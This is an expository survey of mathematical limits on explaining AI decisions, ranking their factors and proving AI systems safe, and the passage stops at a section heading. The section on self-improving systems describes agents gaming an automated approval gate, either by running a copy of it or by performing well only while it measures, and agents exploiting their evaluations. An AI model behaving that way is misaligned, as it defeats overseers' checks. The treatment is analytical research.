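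One number may be enough to explain the score near a single case. Under the same assumptions, "the score is about 0.62" is accurate to within 0.1 for every input within a distance of 0.1 of that case. Rao claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the region's size, however large the region is, but his proof works only for regions this small. For larger ones, he splits the region into small pieces and has a program return the right value for each piece without listing the values, but the program still needs a source for them. A local explanation of a region large enough to contain every input is also a global explanation.

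The local explanation that the proof supports is not very helpful, because a loan applicant learns from it that people almost identical to her would get almost the same score, but not why she got her own. Popular local methods fit a simple formula around her case and rank the factors in it. She learns more from this, but the explanation is only approximately faithful.

Global explanations can also be shorter if they only have to cover data that occur in practice. Suppose the ten measurements always rise and fall together. All the data then lie along the diagonal, which passes through 16 of the trillion cells. For systems that change gradually, Rao shows that the length depends on the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, which measures how quickly the number of occupied cells grows as the cells get smaller. His example is a dataset with 1,000 measurements that lies close to a ten-dimensional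 surface. Covering the surface takes far fewer cells than covering all 1,000 dimensions, but it could still take a trillion or more. The explanation may also be completely wrong away from the surface, so it gives no protection against someone who deliberately looks for unusual inputs.

### A limit that includes performance

Rao starts from a system that is already complex, whereas Suzuki and Wang ask whether a system has to be complex to do its task well. In the slides for a talk on their theorem, they first set aside some easy cases. A chatbot that replies "I am an AI" to every question has a short and complete explanation but is useless. A system that only has to repeat the user's words also has a short and complete explanation. The source code and parameters of a good chatbot explain it completely, but nobody can read them. Their theorem rules out having a complex task, good performance,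 a short explanation and complete faithfulness all together.

The system gives each possible answer y to a question x a probability Q(y|x). When y is the right answer, the system's *surprise* is −log₂ Q(y|x), which is 1 bit if the probability is one half and about 10 bits if it is one in a thousand. Lower surprise means better performance, and developers commonly evaluate language models this way. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the system's probabilities to any precision. The complexity C(y|x) of the answer is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

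For an explanation of n characters in ASCII, a basic alphabet that uses 7 bits per character, Suzuki and Wang prove that

surprise + 7n + 2 log₂(7n + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c,

where the constant c is the same for every system, question and answer. The inequality also holds on average over many questions. If the answers are complex and the system is rarely surprised by them, the explanation has to be long.

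The proof uses a data compression method that lays out all possible answers along a line of length 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. A few binary digits can then identify an answer by specifying a point in its segment. An answer with probability 1/4 takes up a quarter of the line, so two digits are nearly enough. In general, the number of digits is at most the surprise plus four.

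Suppose someone has the question, the explanation and these digits. She can calculate the probabilities from the explanation, draw the line, and see which answer the digits point to. Together, the explanation and the digits are therefore a program that produces the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends, and the constant accounts for the decoding instructions.

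Suppose an answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's surprise is 2,000 bits. The explanation has to supply nearly all of the remaining 8,000 bits, which takes about 1,140 characters if we ignore the constant. That is only about 200 words, so even an answer this complex may have a readable explanation.

Unpredictable events don't make the required explanation longer. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. But the best possible system gives each result a probability of one half, so its total surprise is also a million bits, and "each toss has an even chance of heads" explains the system completely.

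The same holds more generally. The *entropy* of an environment is the lowest average surprise any system can achieve in it. According to a theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the average complexity of the outcomes exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the probabilities plus a constant. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the shortest description of the environment's probabilities. Noise in loan records makes the outcomes more complex, but it increases even the best system's surprise by as much.

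An explanation can be short even when the description of the environment is long. Suzuki and Wang take a simple set of probabilities and move a tiny amount of probability to one outcome that only a very long program can describe. An exact description of the new probabilities has to identify that outcome, so it is also very long. But a simple system that ignores the change performs almost as well, and its explanation is short. They therefore measure a task's complexity by the complexity of the answers rather than that of the underlying probabilities.

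### One decision and a million decisions

An answer can't be much more complex than its own text, because a program can contain the text and print it. For a single question, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. The complexity of one yes-or-no decision is no more than a constant, so the inequality implies almost nothing about it. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, the short statement "it approves this application with probability 0.97" is a completely faithful explanation of the system's response to that application, even though it gives no reason for the response.

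The number of possible answers matters less than their content. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) points out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, although each message can be as complex as we like. Suppose a bank's system sends one of two letters, each with a complexity of 10,000 bits. An explanation that gives the right letter a probability of at least one half needs about 1,425 characters. It needs that length to reproduce the letter's wording, but the reason for sending the letter may be as short as "income below £20,000."

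The bound can be much larger if the explanation must also cover how the system reaches its decision. Suzuki and Wang note that their theorem still applies if the system's internal values count as part of its output. The output for a loan application could then contain millions of numbers.

The minimum length of an explanation also grows when it has to cover many cases. We can treat a million loan applications as one long question and the million correct decisions as one long answer. If the decisions all follow from an income threshold, the answer has very low complexity. If they follow no pattern, its complexity could be about a million bits. Suppose the complexity is 500,000 bits and the system's total surprise is 100,000 bits. The explanation then needs at least 57,000 characters, or about 10,000 words.

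A large batch also makes the constant less important. The constant includes the length of the program that interprets explanations, and a program that can interpret ordinary English is probably much longer than 8,000 bits, which alone would cancel the bound of 1,140 characters in the earlier example. But the constant counts only once, even for a million decisions, so the theorem matters most in practice when one explanation covers a great many cases.

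Whether language models are such a case depends on how complex their task is, and Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can realistically calculate this. They argue instead that computers wrote poor text until very large models arrived, which suggests that no short program writes good text, but they present this only as a hypothesis.

Factual knowledge perhaps gives a better argument. Suppose a model correctly answers a million questions about unrelated facts, and each answer contains 10 bits that can't be worked out from the question or the other facts. A complete explanation has to contain these facts, so it needs about 10 million bits, or 1.4 million characters, which is about 250,000 words. For a reader with an encyclopaedia, "it gives the answer in the encyclopaedia" would be enough, but only because the encyclopaedia has become part of the program that interprets the explanation, so its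 length is included in the constant.

### Whether shortness is a fair test

Suzuki and Wang assume only that an intelligible explanation must be short, and don't otherwise define intelligibility. They support this assumption with the limits of human reading and memory. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, which is at most 233,000 bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the size of the small model above.

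One objection is that people can understand a long text if it is regular. Suzuki and Wang reply that a regular text, such as "01" repeated a million times, has a short equivalent, so if no short explanation exists, no long but regular one exists either.

This reply works for repetition but less well for reference books. A tax code is too long to remember and has no one-page equivalent, yet an accountant can look up the rules that apply to her client. Similarly, the decision tree for mazes had about 40,000 cells, but any one decision took only nineteen questions. People could use a very long explanation of this kind to check a single decision, but to know that the system never does anything dangerous, they would have to go through all of it or have a computer do so. Whether a long explanation is intelligible therefore depends on what people need it for.

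A short explanation isn't necessarily intelligible either. "Choose a move that leads to the best result you can force" completely describes a perfect chess player, and an opponent can learn from it what the player is trying to do, but nobody can work out the moves from it. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list among the limits of their work. They note that current models reuse the same parameters many times, so they perform even more calculations than they have parameters. If an explanation must also let a person predict the system's decisions in a reasonable time, some systems with short explanations would fail, and the true limit would be stricter than the theorem's.

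They also acknowledge that their theorem covers only complete faithfulness. It doesn't directly bound the length of an explanation that is wrong once in a million cases. But a short explanation that assigns probabilities to answers is itself a simpler system, so the inequality applies to it too. If the explanation in the 10,000-bit example is limited to 700 characters, the system it describes must have a surprise of at least 5,075 bits, again ignoring the constant, compared with 2,000 for the original. A company that replaced its system with the explanation would therefore lose a good deal of performance. This loss doesn't determine how often the system and the explanation would disagree about the decisions that matter most.

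Both theorems also assume that an explanation predicts the system's output for every input it covers. Many useful statements don't do this. "The system never approves a loan above £50,000" is short and can be true without exception, even though it doesn't predict what happens to smaller loans. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and neither theorem rules out an entirely correct partial explanation of this kind.

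## Limits on ranking the factors behind a decision

When a bank refuses a loan, it usually gives the applicant a list of the main factors rather than a full account of its model. People use such lists to work out what to change or which factor matters most, but some of the most popular methods for producing them can't reliably show either.

### How SHAP divides the credit

*Feature attribution* gives each input to a model, such as income or age, a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants.

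Suppose a bank approves applicants who have both a high income and a steady job. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have a steady job, and the two are unrelated, so the bank approves a quarter of them. For an approved applicant, the calculation starts from this average and adds the facts about her one at a time. Her income raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/2, and her job raises it to 1. In the opposite order, the job adds 1/4 and the income adds 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each factor a share of 3/8.

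Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's average output for every subset of the factors, and twenty factors have about a million subsets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general. Programs therefore usually estimate them, but the theorems in this area apply even to exact values.

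The two shares add up to 3/4, the difference between this applicant's output and the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls a method *complete* if its shares always add up to this difference. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) instead calls a ranking complete if it puts one factor above the other in every pair. Mathematicians also call such a ranking *total*. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation complete if it has enough detail to show what the model is doing. The shares in the loan example are complete in the first sense, but they don't give a total ranking because they are equal.

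### What happens if a factor changes

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for flexible models such as neural networks, shares from a complete and linear method may be no better than a guess at whether raising a factor would raise the output, although people often read a positive share that way. A method is *linear* if, when the model adds up a separate function of each factor, each factor's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a line from a reference input to the actual one.

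When a model uses only one factor, completeness requires that factor's share to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose a model predicts a patient's improvement from the dose of a drug, and predicts 50 points for a patient on 30 mg. Half of the patients in the comparison data take 10 mg and half take 60 mg. The model predicts 30 points for the first group and 50 for the second, so the average is 40 and the dose gets a share of +10. This calculation uses the predictions at only three doses. Near 30 mg, the predicted improvement could rise or fall by a point with each extra milligram, and the share would be +10 either way, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to raise the dose.

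The dose can also have different shares in two models that make the same predictions near 30 mg. For example, if the model predicted 90 points at 60 mg, the average would be 60 and the dose's share would be −10.

The theorem extends this to models with many factors. For any two ways the output might respond to a factor near a given case, there are two models that respond in these ways although the factor has the same share in both. This holds if the class of models can combine each response with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can, and if some of the comparison data lie outside the area near the case. A rule based only on the share cannot distinguish the two models. If it detects the first response at least 80% of the time, then for some model with the second response it wrongly reports the first at least 80% of the time.

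This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the shares to predict whether raising a factor would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the factor. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but they were also close to chance on images.

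As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. A single prediction at 31 mg shows whether one more milligram would raise the predicted improvement. Harder questions take more queries. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model that reads X-rays responds to a watermark covering ten pixels. If the output changes gradually, about 20,000 predictions give a 90% chance of detecting whether 5% changes to those pixels can shift the output by more than 1%. The number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of factors that vary together. Queries show only how the model responds, so the doctor still needs other evidence that a higher dose would help.

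Scientists often average each factor's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the factors with the lowest averages. This isn't safe either, because a factor can have a SHAP value of zero for everyone in the data and still affect the output, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*.

For example, suppose a bank has four equally common kinds of customer: northern, southern and city customers with standard accounts, and city customers with student accounts. Its model gives northern customers a score of −1, southern customers +1 and all city customers 0. No northern or southern customer has a student account, but the model would give one +7 in the north and −7 in the south. These scores affect the SHAP calculation because it combines each customer's region with account types from the whole dataset. For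 a northern customer, adding the region first raises the average score from 0 to 1, while adding it second lowers the score from 0 to −1. The region's share is the average of these two changes, which is zero. It is also zero for every other customer, although moving from north to south would raise the score of a customer with a standard account by two points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the shares. The shuffled data includes northern students, for whom region has a share of 4. The designer can safely discard any factor whose average share on the shuffled data is small. Many published studies did not take this precaution. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects further cases in which SHAP is misleading and argues that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of publications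 that relied on it.

### Two readings of the same blood pressure

A ranking can also depend on which of several good models the designer happened to train. Suppose a nurse measures each patient's blood pressure twice, a minute apart, and a model uses both readings to predict the risk of a stroke. In one model, the risk score rises by 0.9 points for each unit of the first reading and 0.1 for each unit of the second. In another, the weights are reversed. The readings are equally reliable and almost always agree, so the models are equally accurate. For a patient whose readings are both 20 units above average, SHAP attributes 18 points to the first reading and 2 to the second in one model, and the reverse in the other.

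Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of the factors behind a decision can be faithful, stable and total if two acceptable models give a pair of factors credit in opposite orders. A faithful ranking puts one factor above another whenever the model gives it more credit, a stable ranking stays the same when the designer retrains the model, and a total ranking orders every pair of factors. A stable and total ranking keeps the pair in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof, which the researchers also checked by computer, needs no other assumption. Opposite orders are likely when two factors are strongly correlated, because the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well, usually contains models that rely on either one.

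In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. Even when factors are correlated, their order is stable if one has a clearly stronger effect, but how much stronger it must be is uncertain. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, the order reversed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models in one of their experiments, but never reversed in another.

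Which condition to give up depends on what the ranking is for. A loan applicant wants to know why a particular model refused her, so she doesn't need a ranking that also fits models the bank never used. Caraker and colleagues worry about a lender whose stated reason for a refusal switches between low income and high debt each time it retrains its model. Both reasons may be accurate, because they describe different models, but the applicant could fairly object that the choice of model was arbitrary.

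A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict strokes is less interested in any one model and can average the shares over many. Averaged over the two blood-pressure models, each reading gets 10 points, so they tie. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. In a breast cancer dataset, the least stable pair still reversed in about 30% of comparisons after averaging over 25 models, and stopped reversing only with 50. A tie describes the models as a group, and would mislead a doctor about the first blood-pressure model, which relies almost entirely on the first reading.

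Averages rarely tie exactly, so the scientist also has to decide when a difference is too small to count. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two factors had identical roles, yet the factors' average shares were 4.65 and 3.90. Four networks ranked the factors in that order and one reversed it, but the one that reversed it was the second most accurate. Laberge and colleagues therefore keep only the comparisons that come out the same way in all good models. In this example, both factors rank above a third, the third ranks above a fourth, and the first two are not ranked against each other.

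The designer can also report the disagreement between models, for example by stating that the first reading ranks higher in half of them. Such a statement is stable and accurate, and Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of possible methods doesn't cover rankings with probabilities attached.

### One explanation for many cases

Doctors may also want to apply the explanation of one patient's treatment to another patient. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that recommends insulin based on three tests. In a simplified version, the system recommends 1.5 units for each positive test, up to a maximum of 4. A patient with three positive tests gets 4 units, and SHAP credits each test with 1⅓. A doctor who applied those credits to a patient with two positive tests would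 expect 2⅔ units, but the system recommends 3.

Zhang and colleagues call an explanation *efficient* if it gives the model's exact output for the case it explains, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness. They call a method *consistent* if it gives the same explanation for every case. They prove that a method limited to a class of explanations people find readable can be both efficient and consistent only if the model itself belongs to that class. This is because, as in Rao's complexity gap theorem, a single explanation that is exact for every case is the same function as the model.

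The conflict therefore depends on which explanations the designer allows. If each test must have a fixed credit, the two-test patients require 1.5 units per test, which would give the three-test patient 4.5 units instead of 4. If the designer also allows a cap, the rule "1.5 units per positive test, up to 4" is readable, consistent and exact.

A large neural network may have no readable formula that fits every case. The designer can then ask for a local explanation, or use several formulas that each cover some cases. Zhang and colleagues tried this by dividing photographs into 16 regions and fitting formulas to a network's outputs with some regions hidden. With nine formulas per photograph and at most one hidden region, the error was 31.8 times lower than with Integrated Gradients. Formulas fitted only to slightly altered photographs were much less accurate when more regions were hidden.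 Another option is a formula that leaves out complicated interactions but captures, for example, all the effects of single factors and pairs.

### Explanations that rule something out

The theorems about shares and rankings limit one family of methods, and other kinds of explanation can still be reliable. Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to stop trying to explain opaque models to users after the fact, but even they exclude interpretable models from their criticism.

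Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, propose that an explanation of a single decision should, at a minimum, rule out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the decision alone left possible. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. The shares it assigns to factors depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that match the case in at least one factor. A deep enough tree can give any outputs for a finite set of other cases and still produce the same shares, and collecting SHAP explanations for many cases doesn't help.

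A tree with at most three levels of questions has at most eight different outputs, so a reader who knows this limit can use the shares to rule out some possibilities. A bank could therefore make its explanations more informative by also disclosing a limit on the model's complexity. The test is strict because it counts only what the reader can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some patterns improbable.

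Two other kinds of explanation pass the test even for trees of unlimited depth. One is a rule without exceptions, such as "the model refuses everyone with an income below £20,000 and no savings." If the rule holds for only 99% of these people, it fails the test, since any particular applicant could be an exception. The other is the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which passes because no smaller change would reverse it. In practice, programs search for a small change that may not be the smallest. An applicant may correctly learn that the model would have approved her with £2,000 more income, but she can't infer that it would also have approved her with £1,900 or £2,100 more.

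## Limits on proving that a general system is safe

People can rely on a system they don't fully understand if they know that it never does certain things. For example, a hospital might accept an opaque scheduling program as long as it never deletes patients' records. The hospital needs a proof to be sure of this, but no method can prove it for every program that obeys the rule. Engineers can still write programs that they can prove safe, although this restricts what the programs can do.

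### Safe, provably safe and trusted

In this example, a program is *safe* if it never deletes the records, whether or not anyone knows this. It is *provably safe* if a proof of its safety exists, and *trusted* if people assume it is safe, perhaps because it has done well in tests.

A program can be safe even though nobody can prove it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a program checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and deletes the records if it finds one that isn't. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but a proof of its safety would also prove the conjecture. Someone who trusts the program because it ran for a million steps without incident may be right, but doesn't have a proof.

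### Why no method can check every program

The basic obstacle is Turing's result on the *halting problem*, that no method can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code, then runs forever if the method predicts that it will stop and stops if the method predicts that it will run forever, so the method would be wrong about this program in either case.

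No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. A program that runs a harmless computation and then deletes the records is unsafe exactly when the computation stops, so an algorithm that could decide safety for every program would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, can still be easy to check.

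Unsafe programs are easier to identify than safe ones, because running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the unsafe action, while a safe program produces no such event. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones if a computer must be able to check the evidence for each approval. For some requirements, compliance and violation are both hard to identify. If a program must eventually answer every customer, its answers today don't show that it will answer the next one, and a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer.

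A time limit makes the problem solvable in principle. To find out whether a program deletes anything in its first million steps, the hospital can run a copy on dummy records for a million steps. But Pérez-Acle also proves that, for some programs, any checker that is always correct takes nearly as long as running them to the limit. That wait is acceptable for a program that runs for a second, but much less so for one meant to run for ten years.

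### A question the system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- An *accurate* system never gives a wrong answer, but may answer "don't know."
- A system is *trusted* if some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- A *human-level* system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

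In the simplest version of the proof, a system A predicts whether programs stop, and always gives an answer of some kind. Someone writes a program P that runs A on P's own code. If A answers "stops", P runs forever. If A gives any other answer, P stops. The argument then has four steps:

1. If A answered "stops", P would run forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate system therefore never gives this answer.
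2. A must give some other answer, so P stops.
3. The answer "runs forever" would also be wrong, so A can only answer "don't know."
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that P stops. She has solved a problem that A cannot solve.

In a version about safety, P can delete the records instead of running forever. If A always gives an answer and does no harm itself, P is safe. People who trust A can work this out, but A cannot certify it.

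The conflict remains even if the system can express uncertainty. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that give probabilities, which must be within 25 percentage points of the truth unless the system abstains. They construct a program that runs the system many times, estimates whether it predicts "stops" more than half the time, and does the opposite. The program has at least a 99% probability of stopping, but the system has to abstain.

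"Human-level" has an unusually strict meaning here. A system that outperformed every mathematician on all other problems would still not be human-level, because it could not solve P. People can fail this standard too. Suppose P emails its question to Alice, a mathematician who always replies and never makes a mistake. Alice can't correctly reply that P stops, but Bob, who trusts her, can work out that it does, so Alice is not human-level by this definition.

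The theorem therefore doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does. Bob can conclude that P stops only because he assumes that Alice is accurate. If Alice makes mistakes, P might run forever. A could also work out that P stops if A is accurate, but it can't safely assume that it is accurate. This resembles Löb's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise as showing that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

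### Whether such questions matter in practice

The program P has no practical use, so a system loses little by abstaining on it. A second system could give the right answer, since P runs only the first. Someone could write a new program that runs both, but they would have to do so deliberately. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs and is not typical, though random programs may not closely resemble real software.

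Adversarial cases are more likely if one AI system writes programs that another has to approve. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that propose changes to themselves, which an automated gate accepts or rejects. It proves that if a gate always reaches a decision, it can't accept every improvement and reject everything else. A proposed new version could run a copy of the gate on itself, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that decides partly at random fails too, even if it only has to be right two-thirds of the time on each proposal.

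Moser and colleagues connect this with agents that learn to exploit their evaluations. That problem is real, but it doesn't require self-reference, since an agent can pass a fixed test by memorising the answers, without running a copy of the test. The practical problem is that many gates are easy to exploit, which goes beyond their theorem that no gate is perfect.

The gate can be reliable if it runs each candidate for a fixed time and counts only the score from that period. But Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can raise this score every round while the true score falls. For example, each version might do slightly better in the first hour, when the gate is measuring, and worse for the rest of the day.

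### Systems that change themselves

A safety certificate for one version of a system may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a fixed rule that turns each version into the next, and asks whether an algorithm could determine, for every possible version, whether the update leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. If the update changes the status of some versions but not others, Rice's theorem implies that no such algorithm exists. The proof assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour.

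Gumbau Mezquita concludes that permanent certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are no longer general. His theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it also covers versions whose current safety is unknown. In his example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only one input. The theorem applies to this update, but anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be.

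For some other updates, it may be impossible to determine whether the next version is safe, even if the current version is known to be safe. Suppose each current version takes a number n and reports whether a particular computation has finished after n steps, and the update replaces the report "finished" with a harmful action. All the current versions are safe, but the next version is safe only if its computation never finishes, and no method can decide this in every case.

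Even so, a particular system can keep changing and have a permanent proof of safety. For example, a delivery robot might rewrite its route planner every night while a separate component, which no update can alter, limits its speed to 10 km/h. A single proof about the speed limit covers every future version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids his theorem but reduces the system's ability to improve. His result is therefore an argument against a general method for certifying unrestricted changes, but certifying restricted ones may still be possible.

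The designer could also check the system again after each change, but the system would have to pause until the check was complete, or an unchecked version would be running. Alternatively, a second AI could supervise the first, a third could supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this always leaves the last supervisor unchecked, but he assumes that the supervisors modify themselves too. A small, fixed program that only checks proofs wouldn't need to modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, in which a system needs only approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. The paper concludes that formal obstacles limit self-improvement without ruling it out.

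### Tests with a limited risk budget

A designer who can't prove that changes are safe may test them instead and accept some risk of error. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether she can do this indefinitely. Let δₙ be the probability that the test approves the nth change if it is unsafe, and let tₙ be the probability that it approves the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

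- The sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … must be finite, so that the total risk stays limited.
- The sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … must be infinite, so that the test never stops approving useful changes.

The first condition forces the test to become stricter over time. If safe and unsafe changes can produce the same test results, a stricter test also rejects more safe changes. Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict if δₙ shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, as it does when δₙ = 1/n². The main assumption is that no group of test results occurs only for safe changes. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), some tests can meet both conditions.

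For example, suppose a test scores each proposed change and approves those above a pass mark. Unsafe changes have scores that follow a bell curve, and safe changes have the same curve moved up by one standard deviation. The designer plans a million steps and allows a total risk of 1, which means one wrong approval on average if every proposed change were unsafe. Spreading this risk evenly is best, so the test may approve one unsafe change in a million. The pass mark is then 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change and 3.75 above the average safe one. Even if every proposal were safe, the test would approve only about 87 of the million. Scrivens compares this with a verifier that approves only changes it can prove safe. If it can prove this for half of the safe changes, it approves 500,000 without any risk.

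This comparison depends heavily on how well the test separates safe from unsafe changes. Scrivens reports separations of less than 0.1 standard deviations in three physical systems. At a separation of 0.1, the test would approve fewer than two changes in a million, but at 5 it would approve about 600,000, more than the verifier would. A very good test can therefore be enough for a long time, although in the long run its approvals still grow more slowly than the number of steps.

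The verifier can also limit how much a system improves. Suppose a robot's controller always stays at least 2 metres from obstacles in a fixed set of scenarios, and changing its settings by one unit moves its path by at most 4 metres. Any change of less than half a unit is then safe in those scenarios. But the verifier can approve only versions within half a unit of the original, so even 500,000 approvals might produce very little improvement. To go further, the designer has to verify a new starting point.

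Scrivens tried this method on GPT-2, a small language model, and counted a change as unsafe if it at least doubled a standard measure of the model's prediction errors. All 50 changes inside the approved region were safe. The method would reject all 100 changes outside it, although 92 of those were also safe. Scrivens used samples to estimate how sensitive the model is to changes, so even the approvals were not full proofs of safety.

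### The zero-volume argument

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that training will almost certainly never find a safe policy. Yao's reason is that safe policies occupy zero volume among all the policies a neural network can represent, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

But a set with zero volume can be easy to reach. In the two-action example, let p be the probability of taking the risky action, and suppose a policy is safe only if it never takes that action. The safe set is then the single point p = 0, which a randomly chosen p would almost certainly miss. A designer can reach it by removing the risky action. Training can also come very close, since halving p twenty times takes it from 1 to less than one in a million.

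Yao's theorem about training assumes more than that the safe set has zero volume, because a path across a plane can easily cross a line, which has zero area. It takes as axioms that the safe set is even thinner, like a point in a plane, and that a typical training path misses such sets. However, training paths aren't typical, because an objective steers them towards particular policies, just as gravity brings a marble in a bowl to rest at the lowest point, even though that point has zero area.

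The proof that safe policies have zero volume is also mistaken. In the proof, a policy is safe if its safety margin is at least a certain size, and the margin changes continuously with the network's parameters. Suppose the required margin is 1 and some policy has a margin of 2. By continuity, all policies close enough to it have margins above 1, so they are also safe, and together they have positive volume. In Yao's own sample of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 had a hazard probability below 1%. A stricter standard would leave fewer, and safe policies may be much rarer among large networks. But their rarity would be weak evidence about what training can find, because training does not choose policies at random.

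In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) argues that every useful network must fail catastrophically, because almost all smooth functions are unstable at many points and large networks can approximate almost any function. This is a similar leap, since a network that could represent an unstable function doesn't have to compute one. Many existing networks do make large errors when an input changes slightly, which is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that every useful network must have this weakness.

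Yao's claim about verification is better supported. In the worst case, checking that a policy is safe on every combination of m yes-or-no inputs is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations, and no fast general method is known for this.

### Building a program together with its proof

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But engineers can build a system from a finite set of operations that they have proved safe, instead of starting with an arbitrary model. Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

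For example, an engineer could design a programming language that has no way to delete records. She only has to prove once that no combination of commands can delete a record. That proof covers every program in the language, including those nobody has written yet. She may be unable to tell whether some of these programs ever stop, but she doesn't need to know this to be sure they won't delete records.

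Gumbau Mezquita objects that considering only finite systems doesn't solve the general problem. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety requirement, whether it holds on all possible finite systems. This rules out a universal method, but the engineer needs a proof for only one design, and her proof works for any amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita's more serious point is that checking even a single finite system case by case can take far too long, as with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. This is a good reason to design a system so that a short proof covers all cases at once.

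The engineer has to give up some useful programs that are safe. A hospital that is legally required to erase old records couldn't do so in her language. She could instead allow deletion and require each program to come with a proof that it deletes only those records. A computer can check such proofs quickly, but the hospital would have to reject any safe program whose proof nobody can find. Pérez-Acle proves that every correct set of rules n bits long leaves out some safe program of about n bits, so longer rules can admit more safe programs but never all of them. This may not matter much in practice, since the hospital only needs rules that admit the programs it has to run and no unsafe ones.

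The share of inputs that a proof covers can vary widely between uses. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate for how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The condition it relies on held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, so the guarantee was least often available for the inputs an attacker might choose.

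The engineer also has to state exactly what the program must not do. If her language has no delete command but allows editing, a program could replace every record with blank text, and her proof that it deletes nothing would still be correct.

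## Safety against usefulness in language models

Developers can't yet prove that a large language model will never give harmful answers, so they train it to prefer answers that people judge safe. This training can make the model less useful. Some of the loss is unavoidable, for example when an honest user and a criminal send the same question in the same words. But much of the measured loss, such as lower scores in mathematics, comes from crude training methods, and newer methods avoid most of it.

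### The most safety for a given amount of change

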